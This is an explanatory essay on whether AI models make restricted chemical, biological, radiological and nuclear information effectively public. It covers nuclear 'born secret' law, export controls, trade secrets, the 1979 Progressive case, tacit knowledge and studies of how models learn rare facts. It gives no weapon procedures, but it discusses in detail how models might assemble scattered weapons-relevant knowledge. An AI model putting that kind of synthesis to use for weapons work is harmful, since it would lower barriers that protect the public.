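Using a model on a classified network does not train it. When an analyst asks the model to summarize a secret report, the report is in-context information. The model's parameters do not change, and nothing from the report carries over to the next user's session.

In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* described a plan to train a copy of a company's model on classified material inside an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to get access. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, which credits the story to MIT Technology Review, adds that the results would be separate versions for military use. Neither article is evidence that such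 training has begun.

The civilian counterpart is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy, which also runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, is to train scientific models on the federal government's research data. Much of that data is open but some is not, and the programme's existence does not show which data a given model will learn from.

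None of this directly affects the chatbots the public uses. The Pentagon's arrangement starts with a copy of a commercial model and adds secrets to the copy, so those secrets should not reach the public version. They could leak if someone stole the military version's weights, or if a company broke the rules and reused them. There is no public evidence that either has happened, and it would be wrong to explain a commercial chatbot's surprising answer by assuming it was trained on classified files.

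### If a model knows it, was it public?

Developers of most commercial models train them on other material as well as the internet. A model's answer therefore doesn't show that the information is online, though people sometimes treat it as proof.

The fact that a model knows something doesn't show that it was public. If the model learned it from a scanned book or a licensed journal, calling it public only exaggerates how easy it was to get. But information from a hired specialist's notes or a user's upload may never have been public.

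Proof that a company trained a model on restricted text also does not show that a particular answer came from that text. To establish that the information in an answer is public, the company has to find it in a source that an ordinary person could reach and say how hard it was to find, even if it knows what the model was trained on.

If an open-weight model has learned something from a private source and will repeat it on request, the developer makes that information public by releasing the model, because anyone with a suitable computer can then obtain it.

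## CBRN information withheld by law, publishers and owners

If someone posted a classified nuclear weapon design online, anyone could read it and a crawler could copy it, but American law would still treat it as secret. Export controls would usually stop applying to unclassified data about an engineering firm's own process once the firm posted it online, where a crawler could also copy it.

Restricted information is information that laws, contracts, publishers or owners keep from general access. All four CBRN fields have some, but only the nuclear field has a statute that makes the information itself secret, no matter who produced it.

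### Controlling materials and controlling information

The purposes of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1954 include government control of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The Act is also meant to control the information it calls Restricted Data while spreading unclassified science. Someone who wanted to build a nuclear weapon would therefore face legal barriers to both the material and the knowledge.

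Chemical and biological weapons law deals mostly with materials, facilities and conduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons, requires states to declare certain chemicals and plants, and provides for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Both treaties forbid members to help anyone acquire the weapons, and both encourage members to share science for peaceful purposes. In the United States, laboratories that hold pathogens or toxins on the government's select-agent list must register, and the government vets staff who have access to them. Those rules restrict who may keep a sample but leave the laboratory largely free to publish what it learns.

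Several other rules and practices restrict chemical and biological information. Governments classify the records of their own weapons programmes. Outside the nuclear field, American officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produced or controls, which excludes a university chemist's independent discovery. Export controls cover some technology, funders attach conditions to grants, and editors can refuse a paper. In 2003 a group of journal editors announced that they would reject or modify a paper if its potential for harm outweighed its benefit to society. American criminal law also forbids teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction, even from public information, if the teacher intends them to use the lesson in a violent crime.

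The radiological field has the least secrecy about the weapon itself. Congress wrote the Act's definition of an atomic weapon with nuclear explosives in mind, and the definition is a poor fit for a device that only scatters radioactive material. Most of the restricted information is about security. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* explains that the Act forbids unauthorised disclosure of Safeguards Information, which includes a licence-holder's security measures for radioactive material. The protected measures include those for byproduct material, the legal category for most of the radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry.

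| Field | Main controls on materials and facilities | Main controls on information |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Government control of special nuclear material | Restricted Data, secret even if a private person produced it |
| Chemical | Treaty declarations and inspections | Classified state programmes, export controls, trade secrets |
| Biological | Treaty ban, registration of laboratories that hold listed agents | Classified state programmes, export controls, funders' rules, editors |
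| Radiological | Licences for radioactive sources | Secrecy about security measures |

The biology literature is open, and the materials are hard to control because organisms reproduce and many of the dangerous ones occur in nature. The claim that CBRN information is already public is therefore most often true of biology, where controls on materials also give the least protection. Some scientists want to control biological data as well, through a grading scheme called Biosecurity Data Levels.

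### "Born secret"

Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, or on its use to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post on a Princeton University blog, explain that such data is classified from the moment of its creation, even if an undergraduate working alone comes up with it. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret". Most other secrets start out as open information and become classified only when an official decides to classify them.

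The Department of Energy's regulations are less sweeping than the nickname suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether to classify it. The director must consider whether the information would help a hostile state or terrorists, whether the public would benefit from its release, and whether it is so widely known that classifying it would cast doubt on the system's credibility. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director can't classify it. The regulations presume that basic science and general descriptions of nuclear production are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs and the details of critical production steps are secret.

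The Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary decides whether to classify information that a private person generated without a government contract, and must do so in writing. The department must then announce in the Federal Register that it has classified something, though it need not say what. It has rarely used this power. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, first called the classification of a privately developed uranium enrichment process unique, then corrected itself after the director of classification recalled at least one other case. It is unclear whether a private discovery is classified before the written decision, because the Act's definition has no exception for private work but the regulations make its classification depend on that decision.

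Three other rules matter for text that is already online:

- A leak does not declassify Restricted Data. If the disclosure is credible enough, officials will consider declassifying it.
- People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or comment on apparent secrets in the open literature, because doing so would show readers which claims are accurate.
- Unclassified facts can become secret in combination. Two facts may together form a classified statement, and a large collection of unclassified items may merit classification because of how someone selected or arranged them.

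A shop's opening hours and its owner's holiday dates illustrate the last rule. Each is harmless alone, but together they show when the building is empty.

Under these rules, a web crawl can contain Restricted Data that no one with a clearance may publicly point out. A developer can remove pages by subject, but it cannot check them against the department's classification guides, which are restricted. The regulations also require anyone who intends to release material that may contain Restricted Data to have the department review it first. Employees of weapons laboratories know this rule well, but its wording also covers companies and private individuals.

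In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) published a rule under which the regulations would expire five years after the rule took effect, unless the Secretary extended them. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July, but the department promised to withdraw it if it received significant objections. Expiry would remove the tests for deciding what should be kept secret and the requirement for the Secretary's signature, but the Act's definition of Restricted Data would remain.

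### What export law counts as published

Export controls cover information as well as goods. An engineer can export controlled technical data by emailing it abroad or by explaining it to a foreign colleague in the United States. The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules for dual-use technology, exclude information that is already public.

The exclusion is in a section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Published*. Unclassified technology counts as published once it is available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. A public website, a public library, an open conference or a subscription that anyone may buy is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that a scientist sends to a journal intending it to become public on acceptance.

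The definition of "published" used to depend on price. Under an official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, technical manuals that cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000 remained controlled because the price was higher than the cost of reproduction and distribution. The same guidance exempted expensive technology if a copy was in a library open to the public. The government rewrote the definition in 2016. A manual on sale to anyone now appears to qualify at any price, so an existing manual could become "published" even if no one new reads it.

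The exclusion does not cover classified information or documents that a firm shares under a confidentiality agreement. Some encryption software also stays controlled after publication, as do files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm. Regulators do not always treat public access as decisive. They kept control of the firearm files, which replace the maker's skill, even though anyone could download them.

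Export law also controls what people do with information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* (1996) applies the Export Administration Regulations to certain activities of Americans, in any country, that relate to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bureau's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* bars American people and companies from supporting the design or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a licence. Such restrictions can apply even when the item involved is not subject to export control, according to Learn Export Compliance, a site for practitioners.

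An American may therefore hand out a published article but may not help a weapons programme apply it. Stewart relies on the same distinction between text and assistance in warning that a chatbot's troubleshooting could breach export controls. It is not settled whether an automated answer counts as support. The definition includes services that the provider knows may assist a weapons programme, but a company whose model answers millions of questions seldom knows who is asking or why.

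### Trade secrets and process data

Companies also withhold information, usually to protect their business. American law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A chemical or pharmaceutical company's trade secrets might include operating conditions, yields, quality tests and records of failed batches. A company that patents a product must describe it publicly, but may still keep secret much of what it has learned about making the product cheaply and reliably.

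Most of this information has nothing to do with weapons. Some of it is dual-use because making a legitimate product may involve the same equipment or methods as making a harmful one. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality rules protect business information that companies reveal in declarations and inspections.

Trade secrets have much weaker legal protection than Restricted Data. The protection ends once the information becomes generally known, even if a thief published it, although the owner can still sue the thief. Independent discovery is also lawful, so the loom company could not claim theft if a model worked out its test results from public engineering texts. Working out a nuclear weapon design independently does not exempt it from the Restricted Data rules.

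Owners also choose what to keep secret based on its commercial value, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. A company may keep a harmless improvement secret for decades and publish a hazardous detail because no competitor would pay for it. When a company goes bankrupt, its process records may be sold, archived or thrown away.

### A magazine article in 1979

In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. According to Zhang and Henderson, Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees. The government asked a federal court to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act. The magazine replied that the information was already in the public domain and that anyone who searched diligently could find it.

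The government conceded that some of the article's information was public, but argued that its core had never been published and that the danger came from explaining certain concepts together for the first time. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, said in an affidavit that he did not find the article's central concepts in the public literature.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) agreed with the government. He could not find some of the article's concepts in the public realm, and he also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which facts were relevant, asking the right questions and making educated guesses. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and many skilled people, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster, as "a ticket to by-pass blind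 alleys". He issued a preliminary injunction and said that, as far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

The injunction did not keep the information secret for long. According to Middle Tennessee State University's account of the case, others published it, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979. No appeal court ruled on whether the government may suppress a synthesis of public facts. Warren's opinion is still the main judicial discussion of that question, but other courts do not have to follow it.

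### An archive that the government published itself

In March 2006 the US government put captured Iraqi documents on a public website. Republicans in Congress had pressed for the release. They hoped to "leverage the Internet" to find evidence of the dangers Saddam Hussein had posed before the war, according to a New York Times report quoted by Talking Points Memo. The documents came from 48,000 boxes, far more than officials could translate and study quickly.

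Weapons experts thought roughly a dozen of them should not be public. *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (Broad, 2006) reports that scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained about sensitive nuclear information two weeks before the site closed, and that officials quickly removed two documents. The government shut the whole site in November, after the Times asked about further complaints.

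The Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* reports that officials had reviewed the documents and cleared them for release. An official's approval is therefore poor evidence that a document is harmless, particularly when the collection is large and the reviewers are rushed. A developer that filters billions of web pages has the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

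The Washington Times (2006) disputed the experts' alarm in an editorial, arguing that the documents could reveal useful secrets only if Iraq's programme had been more advanced than those of the countries or groups that might read them. This is a reasonable objection to the more dramatic reports, but the test is too strict. A country that is ahead overall may still learn something from another's work, and a less advanced reader may learn a great deal. The public record does not show whether anyone learned anything useful from the documents.

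### Two bird-flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, submitted papers to leading journals on whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the research. One of the lead scientists had already described his results at a conference.

The government asked a panel of outside advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to examine the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could not stop publication, and the research was not classified. The researchers and editors agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the full papers only to people who needed them for public health. In February 2012 participants at a World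 Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and favoured full publication after a delay.

The board changed its advice in March 2012, after receiving revised papers and more information. It unanimously supported publishing the Wisconsin paper in full, and supported the Dutch one by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared by the end of June. Supporters of publication thought the findings would help scientists recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents thought few surveillance teams could use the details and that anyone could misuse them.

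In a separate dispute, the Dutch government held that sending the paper to a journal abroad required an export licence. The Dutch scientist objected but applied, and received one in April 2012. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. The current American rule, by contrast, treats an unclassified manuscript submitted for open publication as already published.

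In response to the controversy, the US government told its agencies in March 2012 to review research on certain dangerous pathogens early enough to catch problems before publication. An agency could ask a scientist to change an experiment or leave details out of a paper, classify the work, or withdraw its funding. The government has revised these policies several times since, but they largely do not cover scientists who work without its funding.

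The Federation of American Scientists had anticipated a dispute like this during the Progressive case. In a brief that impressed Warren, it warned that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction that nobody should publish, but also raise policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

### Whether secrecy survives a copy

Erwin Knoll, the editor of The Progressive, called the secrecy system oppressive and ineffective, and argued that open debate would make the country safer. His side also said that other nations had the information or could get it. On this view, secrecy after a leak mainly keeps honest people uninformed, because a determined adversary will find a copy.

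Warren thought delay was valuable in itself. He noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test. He also recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had missed an elementary point about chain reactions, and that no one noticed for about a year. The number of countries is weak evidence that secrecy works, since a hydrogen bomb also requires materials, factories and money. The French example is better evidence that not knowing a simple idea can delay experts.

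Another reason to keep a secret after a leak is that the person who finds the copy may not know whether it is genuine, complete or correct. The ban on official comment preserves that doubt. The Federation of American Scientists, which has long criticised excessive government secrecy, also declines to publish detailed blueprints of working nuclear weapons, although it says such records can be found in the public domain.

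Much of the disagreement depends on the kind of secret. Taking down a document does not help once people have understood the idea in it, which may fit in one sentence. But process data may fill volumes, and a copy with missing pages or a few wrong numbers may be worthless. Obscurity also delays a state less than it delays an amateur, because a state can pay specialists to search for documents and test them.

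A language model narrows that gap by sparing its user the search. But training a model on a leaked document does not authenticate it, and the model may mix accurate passages with rumours, mistakes and deliberate fakes from the rest of its training data, so the user still has some reason to doubt the answer.

### Can a model produce Restricted Data?

A model that draws only on textbooks and websites might still assemble an answer that the government would classify if a weapons laboratory had written it. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would treat giving that answer as communicating Restricted Data. They rely on the born-secret doctrine, under which independent discovery is no defence, and on the government's argument in the Progressive case that combining public concepts can create a secret.

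They distinguish between the model and its answers. If a company keeps the weights private and can block the dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. Anyone may be able to retrieve the information from an open-weight model, so its weights might be secret from the moment training encoded the information in them. The Energy Department's regulations give this some support, because they define classified matter as anything physical or electronic that "contains or reveals" classified information. Weights may reveal what a document said even though they don't store it as a file would.

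To commit a crime under the Act, a person who communicates the data must also intend to injure the United States, or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it or to give a foreign nation an advantage. In Zhang and Henderson's reading, Warren inferred that belief largely from the harmfulness of the information. They suggest that AI companies' public warnings about CBRN risks could serve as evidence against the companies. If so, companies would have a legal incentive to say less about the dangers of their models.

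Their argument has weaknesses. They describe Morland's information as publicly available, but Warren found that part of it was not, so his decision offers less support for suppressing an answer that only rearranges published facts. The regulations also require the Secretary to decide in writing before the government classifies private information, and they allow officials to leave widely known facts unclassified. A model's answer may also be wrong, and Congress probably did not mean to protect a design that would not work. Courts have not settled how far the constitutional protection of speech extends to what a model writes.

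Developers can't check a suspicious model response by publishing it and asking nuclear scientists whether it is right, because the scientists who know may not be allowed to comment and asking could spread the secret. A few companies have therefore let government specialists with security clearances examine their models. Zhang and Henderson want clear thresholds and an evaluation process that smaller developers can use too, since informal contacts with officials may work only for the largest companies. They consider this most urgent for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall after release.

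They also doubt that restricting information will remain the right approach if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments may have to concentrate on later stages of weapon development. The Atomic Energy Act already provides a barrier at a later stage for nuclear weapons by controlling special nuclear material, but governments have no equally strong barrier for a pathogen that occurs in nature.

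## Knowledge that is unwritten or scattered across many sources

Secrecy rules, contracts and paywalls restrict information that someone has recorded. A person trying to make a weapon may also need practical knowledge that nobody has written down, or public facts that have never appeared together, and lifting every legal restriction would not supply either.

### What a published method leaves out

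*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of a book on biological weapons, gives the Dutch bird-flu experiments as an example of how little of a team's skill fits into a paper. The experiments, which American advisers initially wanted to censor, took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but the published article was eight pages long.

Journals limit the length of papers, and scientists write for readers with the same training, so they leave out what those readers already know how to do. They seldom report failed attempts, which could teach a newcomer what mistakes to avoid. They also adapt standard procedures to their own equipment and rarely record the changes.

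Even an author with unlimited space would leave some knowledge out. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for example, could not explain how they keep their balance. The sociologist Harry Collins separates knowledge like this, which is too complex or unconscious to put into words, from knowledge that people could state but that newcomers usually pick up only by working alongside them. A loom fitter could explain, if asked, that he lets the machine warm up before adjusting it, though he might never think to mention it. He could not explain how he feels the right amount of play in the gears.

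In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Other laboratories still struggled to build one without someone who had worked at Berkeley. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the time, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis 2013), an article in the CIA's journal, gives this example.

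Dennis also describes how a skill can stop being a barrier. When PCR, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and learn to operate it. The machine replaced much of the technician's skill, so its users never needed a full written account of that skill.

### Copying the atomic bomb

The sociologists of science MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote the best-known study of tacit knowledge in weapons work, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), drawing on the history of nuclear programmes and interviews with American weapon designers. They reasoned that if documents contained everything a designer needs, a country with a good description of a working bomb should be able to copy it much faster than its inventors built it.

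Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a description of the American bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, that both countries had to redevelop the practical skills for themselves.

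The Soviet case does not isolate the effect of skill very well, because the country also had to build a nuclear industry from scratch after a devastating war. Dennis offers a closer comparison. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had all the Los Alamos documents, but their first two tests still failed. They had chosen unfamiliar designs and materials, though, so the failures don't show whether they could have copied an existing weapon.

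Tacit knowledge can disappear because it is held by people. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapon designers. They argued that if design work stopped and these people trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. Textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted to build the weapons again would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

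They did not claim that a lack of skill makes a bomb impossible, and their research did not rule out a crude device built fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. Dennis similarly expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. The delay gives governments a chance to notice the programme and respond.

### Biological programmes and Aum Shinrikyo

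In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that a biological weapons programme can gather the necessary information and experts and still fail, because success also depends on how its leaders organise and manage the work. She studied the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, and interviewed former participants in the two largest. Living organisms change and react to small differences in handling, so staff need to work together for a long time and share what they learn. Kathleen Vogel, who also studies these programmes, criticises threat assessments that count materials and technology but neglect the social conditions in which people use them.

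The Soviet programme began some 20 years before the American one, but by the 1960s the two had achieved similar results, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply in the roundtable. The Soviet programme expanded enormously in its last two decades and still failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered organisms. She blames secrecy, political interference and an organisational structure that stopped successful teams from passing on what they knew. Some staff also falsified results.

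Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical nerve agent in 1995, failed in its attempts at biological weapons. It had money, a stable base and, until that year, little interference from the police, and its members could read the same published science as anyone else. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the failure partly to problems that also damaged other covert programmes, including fear, poor management and choosing staff for their loyalty. The group also lost practical knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. According to Egert's review, its leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that American statements about how easy such weapons were to make might be a trick to make terrorists waste their time.

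It is hard to say how much of Aum's failure was due to missing skill, since the group had so many other problems. Aum is also only one case, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that it operated more like a state than most terrorists can. A better-run group with the same gaps in its knowledge might have overcome them.

Her critics also questioned her definition of success, which requires a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered and excludes cruder attacks. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, pointed out that an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. He added that South Africa's programme supplied poisons for assassinations, which was its main task. She replied that the Soviet release was an accident involving an agent still under development, not the use of a finished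 weapon. That distinction is fair when analysing military programmes, but the difficulties that prevent a programme from producing a reliable weapon may not prevent a release that kills many people.

### Putting public pieces together

Information can also be hard to obtain because it is spread across many sources. Suppose the mill's owner wants a replacement gear cut for her loom. A museum catalogue lists the number of teeth, an engineering handbook explains how to cut them, and an old advertisement mentions that the maker changed the gear partway through the production run. A hobbyist's page gives the wrong diameter. Every fact she needs is public, but no single source has full instructions for making the part.

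She has to find sources that describe the same thing in different terms, recognise which of them apply to her machine, and notice that the diameter conflicts with the handbook. Reading more may not settle which is right, and she may have to measure the worn gear or pay for a trial part. An experienced engineer would be faster because he would know what was missing and which number looked odd.

Judge Warren gave weight to the work of assembling scattered information when he stopped The Progressive from publishing its article in 1979. Counting the public facts in an AI model's answer therefore understates the answer's value to someone who could not have assembled it.

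### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, the laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore tested what a few capable physicists could do if they were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons and had access only to unclassified technology, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). American analysts were worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would next acquire nuclear weapons.

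The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, gives the fullest account. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently completed doctorates in physics, began the work in spring 1964. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because they could have learned from an expert's facial expression whether an idea was right or wrong.

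The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three. The physicists produced a design on paper, and the "test" in April 1967 was hypothetical. They thought the design was credible without a real explosion. After their final briefing at the laboratory, they learned that the experts had concluded the device would have worked, with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

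The physicists' summary report is a clear example of how public information can be combined into something secret. They needed security clearances because anything they designed would be classified from the start. When the Energy Department later released the report, it removed the bibliography and the discussion of the published works they had used. Anyone could have read the individual works, but a list of the useful ones would have spared a reader much of the work of finding and selecting them.

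The three designers were trained physicists, although the experiment is often cited as proof that amateurs could design a bomb. James Frank, the weapon designer who edited the report, put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also had a well-stocked technical library and experts to judge the result. A novice working alone might produce a wrong design and have no way to find out.

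They also never had to build anything. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), a sceptical blog post by a historian, points out that designing a bomb on paper is far easier than producing the material, making the parts and assembling them safely. The report's own estimate for producing the material included a staff of several hundred. The experiment showed that able specialists could reconstruct much of the theory from public sources, but it is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument because it did not test the manufacturing skills they thought so important.

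### Can a model hold tacit knowledge?

Many practical details that journals leave out are recorded elsewhere. People discuss failed procedures on forums and demonstrate techniques in videos. A doctoral thesis has room for problems that a short article omits, and a laboratory's troubleshooting records may consist mostly of such problems. Developers can also pay specialists to write down what they know. These sources weaken a common argument for discounting the risk from chatbots, which is that they learn from text and so cannot have learned what nobody wrote down. The argument is more convincing for physical skills such as a fitter's sense of touch.

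Specialists often find it hard to explain their own judgement. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using a model to infer the unstated knowledge behind experts' decisions and put it into words that can help novices. The method needs a record of expert behaviour. From a log of the samples a technician rejected, a model might infer what she looks for, but not how she handled them.

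Scholars disagree about whether language models can acquire tacit knowledge, partly because they use the word "tacit" differently. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises both sides. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgement formed in conversation within small expert groups, which language models cannot currently reach. If so, a model may be better at finding scattered claims than at telling which of them specialists quietly disbelieve. Budding argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge, but uses the term to mean internal structure that systematically produces certain behaviour. A model could have that structure and still lack the judgement that Collins and Thorne describe.

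AI developers use the term "tacit knowledge" more loosely. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unpublished multiple-choice test on biological threats. Its tacit-knowledge questions are meant to be so obscure that an outsider would have to contact a paper's author or know people in the field, while its troubleshooting questions are meant for people who have tried the procedure. In August 2025, every model tested scored above 63 per cent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. Because the answers can be written down, the test covers knowledge that is rarely stated rather than knowledge that cannot be put into words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a suitably limited claim that AI systems can provide "some kinds of" tacit knowledge.

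People acquire tacit knowledge largely through trial and error, and a model's advice after each failed attempt could reduce the number of attempts. The usual objection is that reading about a skill is not the same as having it, and the mill's owner might still make a clumsy first adjustment after a model told her exactly what the fitter checks. But if Dennis is right that missing skill mostly causes delay and expense, a model could weaken the barrier without having any manual skill itself. Researchers run trials in real laboratories to find out how much difference such advice makes.

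*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models often raised novices to expert level or above, and suggests that models may be lowering the barriers of expertise and tacit knowledge. The tasks were "in silico", meaning that people did them on a computer. The study is therefore good evidence that models help novices find, interpret and combine information, but much weaker evidence about what the same people could do with living material. Computer-based results can't settle whether models lower the tacit knowledge barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was doubtful in a podcast described by George Mason University (2024), arguing that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve.

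Many barriers have little to do with information. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, said in an interview that getting information from a model is "one small step" on a long path that also requires materials, testing and the motivation to continue. A model would not fix the mistrust and bad management that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in covert programmes. But people who hide their work cannot ask outside specialists why it keeps failing, and a model could partly make up for that.

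## How a model learns facts and infers unstated ones

As the loom example showed, a model may fail to learn some facts in its training corpus and may infer others that are missing from it. Each training step changes the parameters only slightly, so a model usually has to be trained on a fact many times before it can recall it.

### How often a fact has to appear

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25 per cent of questions right when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. The counts overstate how often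 each fact appeared in the training data, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the corresponding question.

People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects aren't simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, first on all of C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, and then on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but made little difference where there had been only a few, because a model of that size had got most of those questions wrong even with the documents.

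Larger models recall more rare facts, but the gains come slowly. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions on rare facts well. Developers have since trained on far more text, in which a rare fact turns up more often, so that estimate is mostly outdated, but larger models still recall more. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work when the scientist's papers had 10 to 50 citations.

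Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50, and used software to check the references. For 16 models of known size, accuracy roughly followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three symbols are constants fitted to the data. Size and number of publications explained 60 per cent of the variation. In a simpler straight-line fit, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 0.22 in Meta's Llama family, while a tenfold increase in publications raised it by about 0.08 across all the families. On those figures,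 a model ten times larger would do about as well on a topic with several hundred times fewer publications. If one model can't recall an obscure subject, that is poor evidence about a much larger successor. Still, the number of publications is only a rough guide to how often a topic appears in a corpus, and a model that can cite a paper may know little of what is in it.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) describes experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if their training text stated it in several different sentence patterns, so repeating the same sentence was not enough. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rose with both the frequency of the name used in the question and the frequency of the thing it refers to. If weavers and engineers have different words for the bars in the cloth, a model might answer correctly only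 when the question uses the engineers' word.

Developers can create this variety artificially. For one experiment in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) had a language model write each invented biography in 40 different ways. A developer that restates its best documents in synthetic text may therefore teach a model facts that it would not have learned from the originals alone.

### How much a model can store

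Researchers measure a model's capacity as the number of bits it has stored per parameter. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much models can store by training them on biographies of invented people, whose details were picked at random from lists. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so a birth date takes about 16 bits to specify. The lists of cities, universities, subjects and employers were shorter, and one person's details come to about 47 bits, not counting the name. The researchers calculated how many bits each model had stored from how accurately it recalled the details. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. A fact can appear 1,000 times in a single pass through a corpus if enough documents state it.

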